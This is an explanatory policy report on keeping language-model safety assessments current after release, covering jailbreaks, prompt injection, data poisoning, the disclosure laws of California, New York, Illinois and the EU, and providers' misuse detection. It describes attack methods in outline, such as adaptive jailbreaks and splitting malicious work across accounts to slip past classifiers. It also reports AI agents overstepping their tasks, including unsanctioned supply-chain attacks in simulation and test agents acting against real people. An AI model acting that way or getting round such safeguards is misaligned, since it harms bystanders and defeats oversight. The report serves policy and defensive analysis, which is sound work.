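# Transparency requirements, controlled testing and recourse for assessing the safety of language models after release

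## How attacks cause harm and why one safety test is not enough

A large language model is a computer program that answers written requests with text, code or commands to other software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. To make one, a developer feeds a vast amount of writing through a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and adjusts them until the program is good at predicting what comes next. The developer then trains the program further to follow instructions. US state laws use the term "frontier developer" for a company that trains models using more than a set amount of computation, usually 10^26 operations.

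Developers test a model before release, partly to find out whether someone could use it to hurt people. After release, people keep attacking the model for as long as it is in service, and some succeed. The developer may also change the model or its protections several times. A safety finding from launch therefore describes the current system less accurately over time, and someone has to update it.

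### Safeguards and agents

A model that has learned chemistry can explain poisons as well as soap, so developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful output or action. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, as when the developer trains it to refuse certain requests. Others surround it, such as filters on questions and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns across an account, and limits on who gets access to what. Developers usually combine several. A system card is a developer's own published account of a model's tests and protections. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier scans every conversation for biology and cybersecurity topics, and a slower reasoning model assesses whatever the classifier flags and can block the reply.

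An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps on someone's behalf. Developers build agents by wrapping a model in software that lets it use tools such as a browser, an inbox or a payment account. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, notes that people already trust agents with high-stakes jobs like transferring assets. This makes a successful attack more harmful. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if someone reads it and acts on it.

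### How people attack models

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The attacker is the user, and the victim is usually someone else. Suppose a man wants to get into his former partner's email account. He asks a chatbot to write a fake security notice from her email provider. The chatbot refuses, but he keeps reframing the request until it writes one. She then loses her account, even though she has never used the chatbot.

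Automation makes that kind of persistence easy. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the AI Security Institute asking a chatbot about making anthrax. The chatbot refused. The testers then used a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts, and the model eventually produced the instructions. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Whoever finds one can share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

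In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. This works because the model reads the user's request and the page as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which instructions it should follow. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to compare prices for a pram, and a fraudster has planted a line on one seller's page telling any visiting agent to send over the customer's address and card details. If the agent complies, the shopper is the victim, despite having done nothing wrong.

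Data poisoning happens much earlier, through the material used to train a model. The attacker plants material where a developer is likely to collect it, and the model learns a flaw from it. Sometimes the flaw is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger. For example, a supplement seller might fill web forums with false advice for people with kidney disease. Months later, a chatbot could repeat the advice to a patient, who gets sicker. The seller would not need access to the chatbot, and the developer may not know where the answer came from. In October 2025, the AI Security Institute described its study of backdoors with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute as the largest of its kind to date. It warned that poisoning may be easier than people had believed and reported that even tiny corruptions can persist through training.

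Finally, an attacker can remove safeguards by training the model further. This is easiest with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A fraud ring could train away such a model's refusals and use it to write affectionate messages to lonely pensioners until they send money. No company sees those conversations, and the developer cannot patch weaknesses in copies it does not host. The AI Security Institute found that basic techniques remove trained refusals cheaply and that whoever runs the model can switch off any extra monitoring. Closed models have a milder form of this problem when their developers let customers fine-tune them (adapt them with extra training).

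Stripping safeguards from open-weight models matters more as those models become more capable, and they are catching up with closed models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap holds, a hacking ability that a company now keeps behind filters will be available without them in roughly half a year.

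### Accidents, control incidents and emergent harm

All four attacks lead to what we can call attack-driven harm, which happens when someone deliberately makes a model act against its safeguards or its operator's wishes. Plenty of harm involves no attacker. For example, a chatbot might accidentally tell a parent the wrong dose of a child's medicine.

In a control incident, an AI agent crosses its operator's limits without being told to by the operator or an attacker (the US federal definition is more detailed). The AI Security Institute had such an incident while testing agents' hacking ability. It had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute reported this in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure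 environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the repairs: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of the tests, and new test designs.

The same behaviour appears in simulation. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model carried out attacks nobody had asked for, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Testers had asked it only to complete a cyber evaluation. Other language models simulated the scenarios in full, so no action reached a real system. The testers turned off the classifiers that would normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt.

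The remedy for a harm depends on its cause. A jailbreak calls for stronger safeguards and perhaps for finding the attacker, but neither does much to stop a model from giving a wrong drug dose by mistake. Different causes can also look identical from the outside. When an agent deletes a customer's files, it may have misread the request, followed an injected instruction or overstepped by itself, and often the only way to tell is to check the logs. Reporting rules therefore tend to be based on the event rather than its cause. An incident is an event in which a model caused or contributed to harm, as a given law or guideline defines it. A near miss is an event that caused no harm but foreseeably could have.

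Emergent harm can overlap with all the harms above. It appears through use, scale or combination with other systems, and tests of the model alone did not show it. For example, an email assistant and a calendar tool might each pass every test, but once somebody connects them, a stranger's meeting invitation can carry an injected instruction into the user's inbox. Emergent harm can also occur without an attacker. In the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% of 2,028 people surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. When the companion app CharacterAI went down, negative posts in its Reddit community jumped, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. Posts in one forum are weak evidence of how common dependence is, but a tester who graded the app's replies one by one could not have detected it.

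### Why a safety finding goes out of date

Developers and outside experts measure safeguards mainly by red-teaming, in which they make authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. They often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions. The rate means little without those conditions, because it applies only to the version of the model and safeguards tested, the attacks used, and the date of the test.

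New model versions come out quickly, and test results change with them. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI measured a refusal rate of 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Results for a single model can also differ widely depending on which safeguards are running, so anyone who quotes a result needs to know which ones were. While OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, its best automatically discovered universal jailbreak had a 10% success rate against the full system. After OpenAI added protections, the success rate for that attack fell to zero.

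Newer models are not always safer. In data from a public attack competition, the AI Security Institute found almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). A more capable model can even be easier to break, for example when it and the attacker communicate in a code that a weaker monitoring model cannot decode. According to the institute, some models have stronger safeguards because their developers put more work into them.

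The choice of attack matters just as much. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested four families of automated attack on two Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Static obfuscation, which disguises a request in a fixed way, hardly ever worked. Adaptive attacks, which revise each attempt based on the last, accounted for most of the successes. A tester who used only static attacks would have concluded that the models were nearly unbreakable. Results also depend on how successes are counted. The first version of the study counted an attack as successful when most of three judge models agreed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which added the newer Fable 5.1, required agreement from at least four of five judges.

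Two teams can also reach different results on the same model. Four private firms attacked GPT-6 Astra before its release and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for getting past the policy while leaving the model's abilities intact. OpenAI, with access to the model's reasoning and the internal policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and then added mitigations. Sometimes people disagree about whether a jailbreak happened at all. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

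A safety test result can also become outdated even if the developer never changes the model, because attackers learn from each other and published techniques accumulate. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Safety tests that models passed before then did not include this method.

Experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that even thorough testing before launch may not leave a lasting margin of safety. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one high-end AI chip, or the equivalent) searching for universal jailbreaks in that model. The AI Security Institute's testers still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours.

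### What the UK institute's testing shows

The best public evidence on how safeguards have changed over time comes from the AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. Its testers pose as attackers, with the companies' cooperation. They found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

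In one comparison, the institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system. For the later system, the expert needed over seven hours and a new universal jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

That is real progress, but the comparison covers only two models in one of the most heavily defended areas. Protection elsewhere is uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the AI Security Institute's red team said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), outside testers broke two models for under $300 each, while two others withstood the attacks. The institute also cautions that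 a model's compliance may be a poor guide to actual risk, because the measure ignores whether the answer was correct or whether a beginner could use it.

Newer jailbreaks have still taken hours to develop. When the institute tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, it needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, The Decoder reported. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledged that it had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks by launch, but that the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These results neither extend nor refute the 40-fold trend, because they concern hacking while the earlier ones concerned biology, and because the GPT-5.6 testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording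 of the policy, which ordinary attackers cannot.

Safeguards have improved, some of them by a lot, but nobody has shown that any of them is complete. OpenAI itself considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model built on deep learning. A good safeguard delays attackers, and the AI Security Institute thinks this is worthwhile because it gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes easy to obtain and common. But the seven hours of expert work needed to get past a safeguard can change, and only testing again can show how much work it takes now.

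### Disclosure, controlled testing and recourse

Three tools can keep a model's safety assessment current. Disclosure means that a developer must tell the public or an authority which safeguards a model has, what the tests found and which incidents have happened. Controlled testing means running attacks and other trials under conditions that the testers set and record, including trials designed to find unforeseen harms. Recourse lets a harmed person get the harm stopped, corrected or compensated, and lets a developer or authority repair or withdraw a faulty system. Testers need disclosure to know which version is live and where things have already gone wrong. Without testing, the public has only the developer's word. Retesting shows whether a repair worked, and complaints from harmed people alert testers to problems they had not thought of. Outsiders can also send flaw reports, which notify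 a developer that someone can make a model or safeguard fail. A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak, for example, is more likely to report it where a safe harbor exists, meaning a promise or rule that protects people who test or report in good faith from penalties.

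## What developers must publish about models and safeguards

Disclosure rules for advanced AI models centre on two documents. A safety framework is a company's standing plan for assessing and limiting serious risks across all its models. A model report covers one model and is published with it, often as part of a system card. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have rules about these documents. Few of the rules deal directly with jailbreaks or other attacks, so developers largely decide how much to disclose about them.

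### Who has to publish

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The act applies to frontier developers, whose models are trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

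New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's governor signed that state's law in July 2026. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. However, Illinois gives companies until 2028 to publish a framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

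These thresholds leave out many companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a business that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under RAISE. A clinic that connects another company's model to its patients' records therefore does not have to report, even though an injected instruction may do its damage through that connection. Models trained with less computation are also exempt, even if they are easy to misuse. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the definitions that the department must review every year from 2027.

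The EU's rules apply more widely. Article 53 of its AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk". The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 55* defines this as a risk that is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to things like health, security or fundamental rights. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

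### The safety framework

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what mitigations it then applies, how it reviews them before release, and how it uses outsiders to check the risks and the mitigations. It must also describe the company's approach to technical standards, security for unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, risks from its own use of its models, and revising the framework.

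These requirements concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore excludes large harms spread across separate incidents, such as a jailbroken chatbot helping a thousand fraudsters each rob a different pensioner.

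The wording also leaves companies free to be vague. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft would have made companies describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators dropped that phrase, along with a requirement for independent audits from 2030. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* restores some of the detail. It covers the same ten matters but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" them. Nobody yet knows how much difference this will make.

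All three states require companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Without this rule, a company could quietly replace a strict promise with a weaker one, and outsiders would have to compare the two versions line by line to notice.

Companies that sign the EU code supply their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. In the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025), signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations work, and the chapter treats model evaluations as integral to the model's entire life cycle. Continuous assessment is better suited than an annual review to the problem of safety findings going out of date.

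One framework can serve several of these regimes. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it described as explaining how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. The document has sections on model reporting, advice from outside experts, responsibility for managing risk, and changes to the framework. OpenAI still bases its internal decisions on its older Preparedness Framework.

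### The report that accompanies each model

In all three states, a frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The basic report contains little about safety. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

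Large frontier developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results of those assessments, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their framework. A system card that contains all this is enough. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check companies' claims more easily.

The rules for updating these reports are weaker than the rules for updating frameworks. A developer must publish a new report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and each large developer's framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial. If a company loosens a chatbot's filter because customers complain that it blocks too much, the chatbot becomes easier to jailbreak. But the underlying model is the same, so the company could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to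 publish a new report. It could conclude the same when attackers invent a better technique. In both cases, the old report stays online with no sign that it is out of date.

Some companies have voluntarily gone further. In 2025, OpenAI launched a web page where it could keep posting safety results after a model's release, including how easily people could get around the model's restrictions, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Such a page can solve the updating problem only while the company maintains it.

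None of the three states requires a public report on models that a company uses only internally. Large frontier developers instead send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

In the EU, Article 53 requires developers to produce technical documentation for the AI Office, information for companies that want to build the model into their own systems, and some material for the public, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* adds that signatories commit to keeping their documentation up to date, even without a new release.

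### What developers may withhold and what they risk

All three state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. EU confidentiality rules protect whatever the authorities obtain under *Article 55*, including trade secrets.

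| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Enacted September 2025 | In force 1 January 2027 | In force 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | Commission can request information and access to models |
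| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California figure comes from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* and the European one from SAIG's guide to providers' duties. Since August 2026, the Commission's powers have included recalling models, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025).

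The state fines are small for large developers. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU maximum would be $300 million. The penalty clauses in California and New York also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that never publishes its basic report breaks the law but faces no fine under those clauses.

All three states also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. These prohibitions may turn out to be the most useful legal constraint. A company can still say very little about its safeguards, but it takes a legal risk if it claims they are much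 stronger than it knows them to be.

### What the rules require about attacks

None of the state laws requires a developer to publish an attack success rate or say whether testers found a universal jailbreak. The developer's framework must cover mitigations and how outsiders check whether they work, and its model report must summarise the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. Some jailbreak results should therefore reach the public if the framework makes jailbreak testing part of those assessments, but otherwise the company can comply without mentioning jailbreaks.

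Companies need to report only on the most extreme misuse, even if they test thoroughly. This requirement clearly covers a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, but probably not a prompt injection that steals a shopper's card details or a poisoned web forum that leads a chatbot to give a kidney patient bad advice.

The EU rules are more direct. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, also called red-teaming. The European Commission's *Recital 114* states that providers can test internally or use independent outsiders, as appropriate, and should do so in particular before a model first goes on the market. Europe therefore has the strongest duty to record attacks, but this duty does not require providers to publish the tests they document.

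### What a useful entry would contain

A bank choosing a model for customer service might want to know how well the model resists attack. The table below shows the kind of entry that would help. The model and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model X 3.2, with the filters that were live on 4 May |
| Date of tests | 6 to 17 May |
| Attackers | Four specialists with 60 paid hours each and no inside information |
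| Attempts | 2,400, spread evenly over 120 forbidden requests |
| Successes | 96 attempts (4%); 31 requests (26%) succeeded at least once |
| Grading | Two experts judged whether each answer would actually work; a third settled disagreements |
| Fixes since | New filter on 25 May; the same attacks then succeeded 5 times in 2,400; no new attacks tried |

The attackers made 20 attempts at each request, and for about a quarter of the requests at least one attempt worked. If the entry gave only the 4%, the model would look fairly safe, even though someone who wants a particular answer can keep trying. The last row shows that the new filter stopped nearly all of the old attacks, but nobody has tried to get around it yet.

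OpenAI has published some of this for GPT-6 Astra. It disclosed the model version, a refusal rate, what four outside firms and its own testers found, and that mitigations followed. This is much more than SB 53 explicitly requires.

Still, the bank could not tell from those results how long a skilled attacker would need today. The firms found no qualifying jailbreak, but that is stronger evidence if they searched for two months than if they searched for two days. The AI Security Institute's six-hour result for GPT-5.5 is easier to use because it includes the attacker's effort, although OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards.

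### Whether disclosure produces only paperwork

A common complaint about disclosure laws is that companies will respond with long documents that commit them to nothing, and there is decent evidence for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), written for the research group SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

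Much of the problem was discretionary language. Companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", and often left it unclear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which suggests they are poorly prepared for emergent harm.

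Under the standard that SaferAI used, a framework should pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection, so that if the first reaches a certain level, the second must as well. For example, a company could promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen unless expert attackers fail to find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours (an illustrative number). An outsider could check this promise more easily than a vague one to apply appropriate safeguards, which nobody can check.

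The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The scoring involved judgement, and the standard came from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on this one. AI risk management is young compared with aviation safety, so low scores are not that surprising. But the study also compares AI companies with each other. A company that adopted its peers' best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who decides and who checks, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%.

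Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly justifying it. The 30-day rule addresses this problem, but not commitments that were vague to begin with. The penalties may even encourage vagueness, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes every precise promise a legal risk. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework under SB 53.

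Model reports can also lack detail. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), grades developers item by item on what they disclose. CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosure of how it acquired the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models. The system card listed public information, material from partners, and material from users and trainers. This description would fit almost any large model, and it would not help anyone trying to work out where an attacker might have planted poisoned data.

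The complaint fairly describes many current documents, but it is a weaker argument against requiring them. Critics can at least score a published framework, and an attorney general can enforce the promises in it. The better remedy is to require specific contents, such as the items in the bank's table.

### What OpenAI has promised beyond the law

OpenAI supports all three state laws. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's head of global affairs also called for mandatory national safety rules. He proposed requiring developers to notify an organisation promptly in writing if a model, during development or testing, gets past that organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information.

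A week later, on 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary disclosure framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing instances of misalignment, and sets out which examples it will report, how the process works and what each report will include. OpenAI also published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described the new process as a way to report safety issues internally.

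OpenAI promised a disclosure framework after confirming that AI agents had filled a dormant wiki with posts. The framework could reveal incidents that EU reporting rules would miss. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that the wiki incident does not fit neatly into any of the EU's categories of reportable incident, because there was no security breach or measurable harm.

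It will probably tell readers less about attacks. Lehane describes misalignment as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. This fits control incidents well, but in a jailbreak the model is doing what a person wants, and that person wants something harmful. Readers who want to know how often outsiders break OpenAI's safeguards will still need its system cards and independent tests.

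### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Another worry about disclosure is that criminals can read the reports too. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on fully transparent models, whose developers publish the weights, the training data and the whole training process. They found that publishing each of these can make attacks more successful, especially publishing the weights. In ordinary software, openness also helps defenders find and patch bugs, but language models have no simple, robust equivalent of a patch.

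That is a good reason to be careful about publishing a model's inner workings or a working jailbreak, but a much weaker reason to hide test results. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the fact that experts needed six hours to break a model. Harder cases include the exact wording of a safety policy and the reasoning of a monitoring model. The AI Security Institute's testers had both when they broke GPT-5.6's safeguards. Nobody ran the same tests without that information, so we can't tell how much it helped, but a company has reason to keep it private.

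The natural answer is tiered disclosure, in which developers give different readers different amounts of detail. The public would see which version the testers attacked and when, how much effort they put in, how well the attacks worked, and whether the developer has fixed the weaknesses. Regulators would get the full results and the unredacted framework. Vetted researchers would get the attack methods and enough access to repeat them. The bank could then compare models without seeing the attack methods.

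Existing laws contain parts of this system, but with gaps. In California, the developer decides what to redact. It must keep the original, but the disclosure rules do not require it to send the state a copy, so an official who suspects the developer of citing "public safety" to hide an embarrassing result must request the original. Illinois does better by adding an auditor. In the state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer then sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report, so a private firm that the developer pays may know more than the officials who enforce the law.

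The auditor's main task is to check whether the company complies with the law, including whether it follows its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to attack the model to test its safeguards. A company with a vague framework and weak safeguards could get a clean audit because it never committed to stronger ones.

Vetted researchers are the most neglected group. None of the three state laws gives them a right to see unredacted results or to test a model. They could do things that a regulator reading documents cannot, such as repeating an attack after a claimed fix. They could also check whether the public is getting the model described in the report. Zingg and colleagues note that outsiders can use a closed model's responses as a fingerprint to detect whether the company has replaced the model. To check that the public model matches the tested one, researchers need access to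 both the version the developer tested and the one it sells.

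## Detecting attacks in live use

A model report describes how well a model resisted attacks before release. After release, the model's provider (the company that runs it, usually also its developer) has to find attackers among millions of ordinary users, and most attackers look ordinary too. A scammer who asks for an affectionate message in Indonesian makes much the same request as a man writing to his girlfriend.

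### How providers notice an attack

Most detection starts with software. Classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, scan users' prompts and the model's answers. They can block an exchange or flag it for a closer look, as OpenAI's two-stage screen for GPT-6 Astra does. Google also uses classifiers for Gemini, along with protections inside the model, and disables malicious accounts.

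A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss an attacker who splits the work across conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian attacker who developed malware through free accounts in 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did worse when the attacker broke the job into small pieces that looked like ordinary web development.

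Providers compare conversations and accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach that focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. For example, someone in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, using a script that always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. An investigator can learn little from one such batch, but the same format across accounts suggests a single operator.

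Developers also learn of attacks from outsiders. Anthropic reports on nine influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It found seven itself. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner exposed a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led to one in Kenya. Victims can report harm too, but someone who loses money to a scam usually doesn't know which model wrote the messages, or even that a model wrote them.

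### From flag to decision

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research can help people develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous, and the classifier could not distinguish between the two purposes.

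Reviewers then noticed that the researchers planned to do the work at a military institute, although the application suggested they were civilians. Anthropic opened an investigation and found that the request would normally have come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from, and its developer had built a way to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

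Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic also shared its findings with other AI companies and with governments. Some laws require companies to report certain incidents.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the usual steps as detecting, investigating, attributing, disrupting, strengthening safeguards and sharing. Attribution happens only where the evidence allows it, and intent is often the hardest thing to establish. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant harm. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to work on toxins and venoms, and the classifier let most of it through by design, because the same work could lead to new medicines. Anthropic eventually banned those researchers' accounts for hiding their location to evade its regional limits, which is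 much easier to show than an intent to make a weapon.

A ban can also hit an honest scientist, who then needs some way to appeal.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are real attacks. (All numbers here are invented.) A classifier that reads the text catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. It therefore raises 95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

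The classifier is quite accurate, but harmless conversations outnumber attacks by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. If each alarm took a reviewer ten minutes, the provider would need more than 200 people working eight-hour days to review them all.

Now the provider adds an account screen, which checks only the conversations that the text screen flagged. It uses information such as the account's age, payment history and links to banned accounts, but not the text. Of those conversations, it keeps the flag on 90% of the real attacks and 1% of the harmless ones.

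| | Real attacks | Harmless conversations | Share that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the text screen | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both screens | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

Four people could review what is left.

The calculation assumes that the screens make their mistakes independently, meaning that the account screen is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless conversation if the text screen has already done so. If the provider had instead added another text classifier trained on similar examples, both might flag a crime novelist who asks about poisons. If the extra classifier repeated half of the original false alarms, about 5,000 would remain, and fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. An account screen is more likely to avoid flagging the novelist because it uses different evidence. The errors will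 probably still overlap a bit, so the 46% figure is optimistic.

The two screens also miss 14 or 15 attacks a day, or more than 5,000 a year. Five of the daily misses get past the text screen, so the account screen never checks them. The account screen wrongly clears the other nine or ten. Many of these attacks may cause no harm, but a single missed attack could empty someone's bank account or help a person trying to make a biological weapon.

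The provider could catch more attacks by running both screens on every conversation and reviewing anything that either one flags. It would then miss only about one attack every two days, but it would have to review roughly 110,000 alarms a day. This might be worthwhile for a small set of conversations about dangerous pathogens, but it would be unworkable for all conversations.

Attackers who have to try repeatedly are easier to catch. If each attempt has a 14.5% chance of getting past both screens, the chance that three in a row all get past is only 0.3%, again assuming independence. But an attacker who finds wording that works can keep using it, and one who opens a new account for each attempt may never look like a repeat attacker.

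Real providers also cannot be sure what share of attacks they catch, because they cannot count the ones they miss. Red-teaming gives an estimate, but its accuracy depends on how well the testers guess what real attackers do.

### What the threat reports reveal

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports about people who misuse AI. Through automated safeguards and investigations, Anthropic found and banned 832 accounts that broke its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The published case studies cover far fewer accounts in much more detail.

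Many of the cases involve familiar crimes on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages between supervisors and workers, and produce daily reports estimating how much each victim could still pay. Anthropic found a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, over 4,700 Claude-powered personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The apps had told these people that everyone on them was human.

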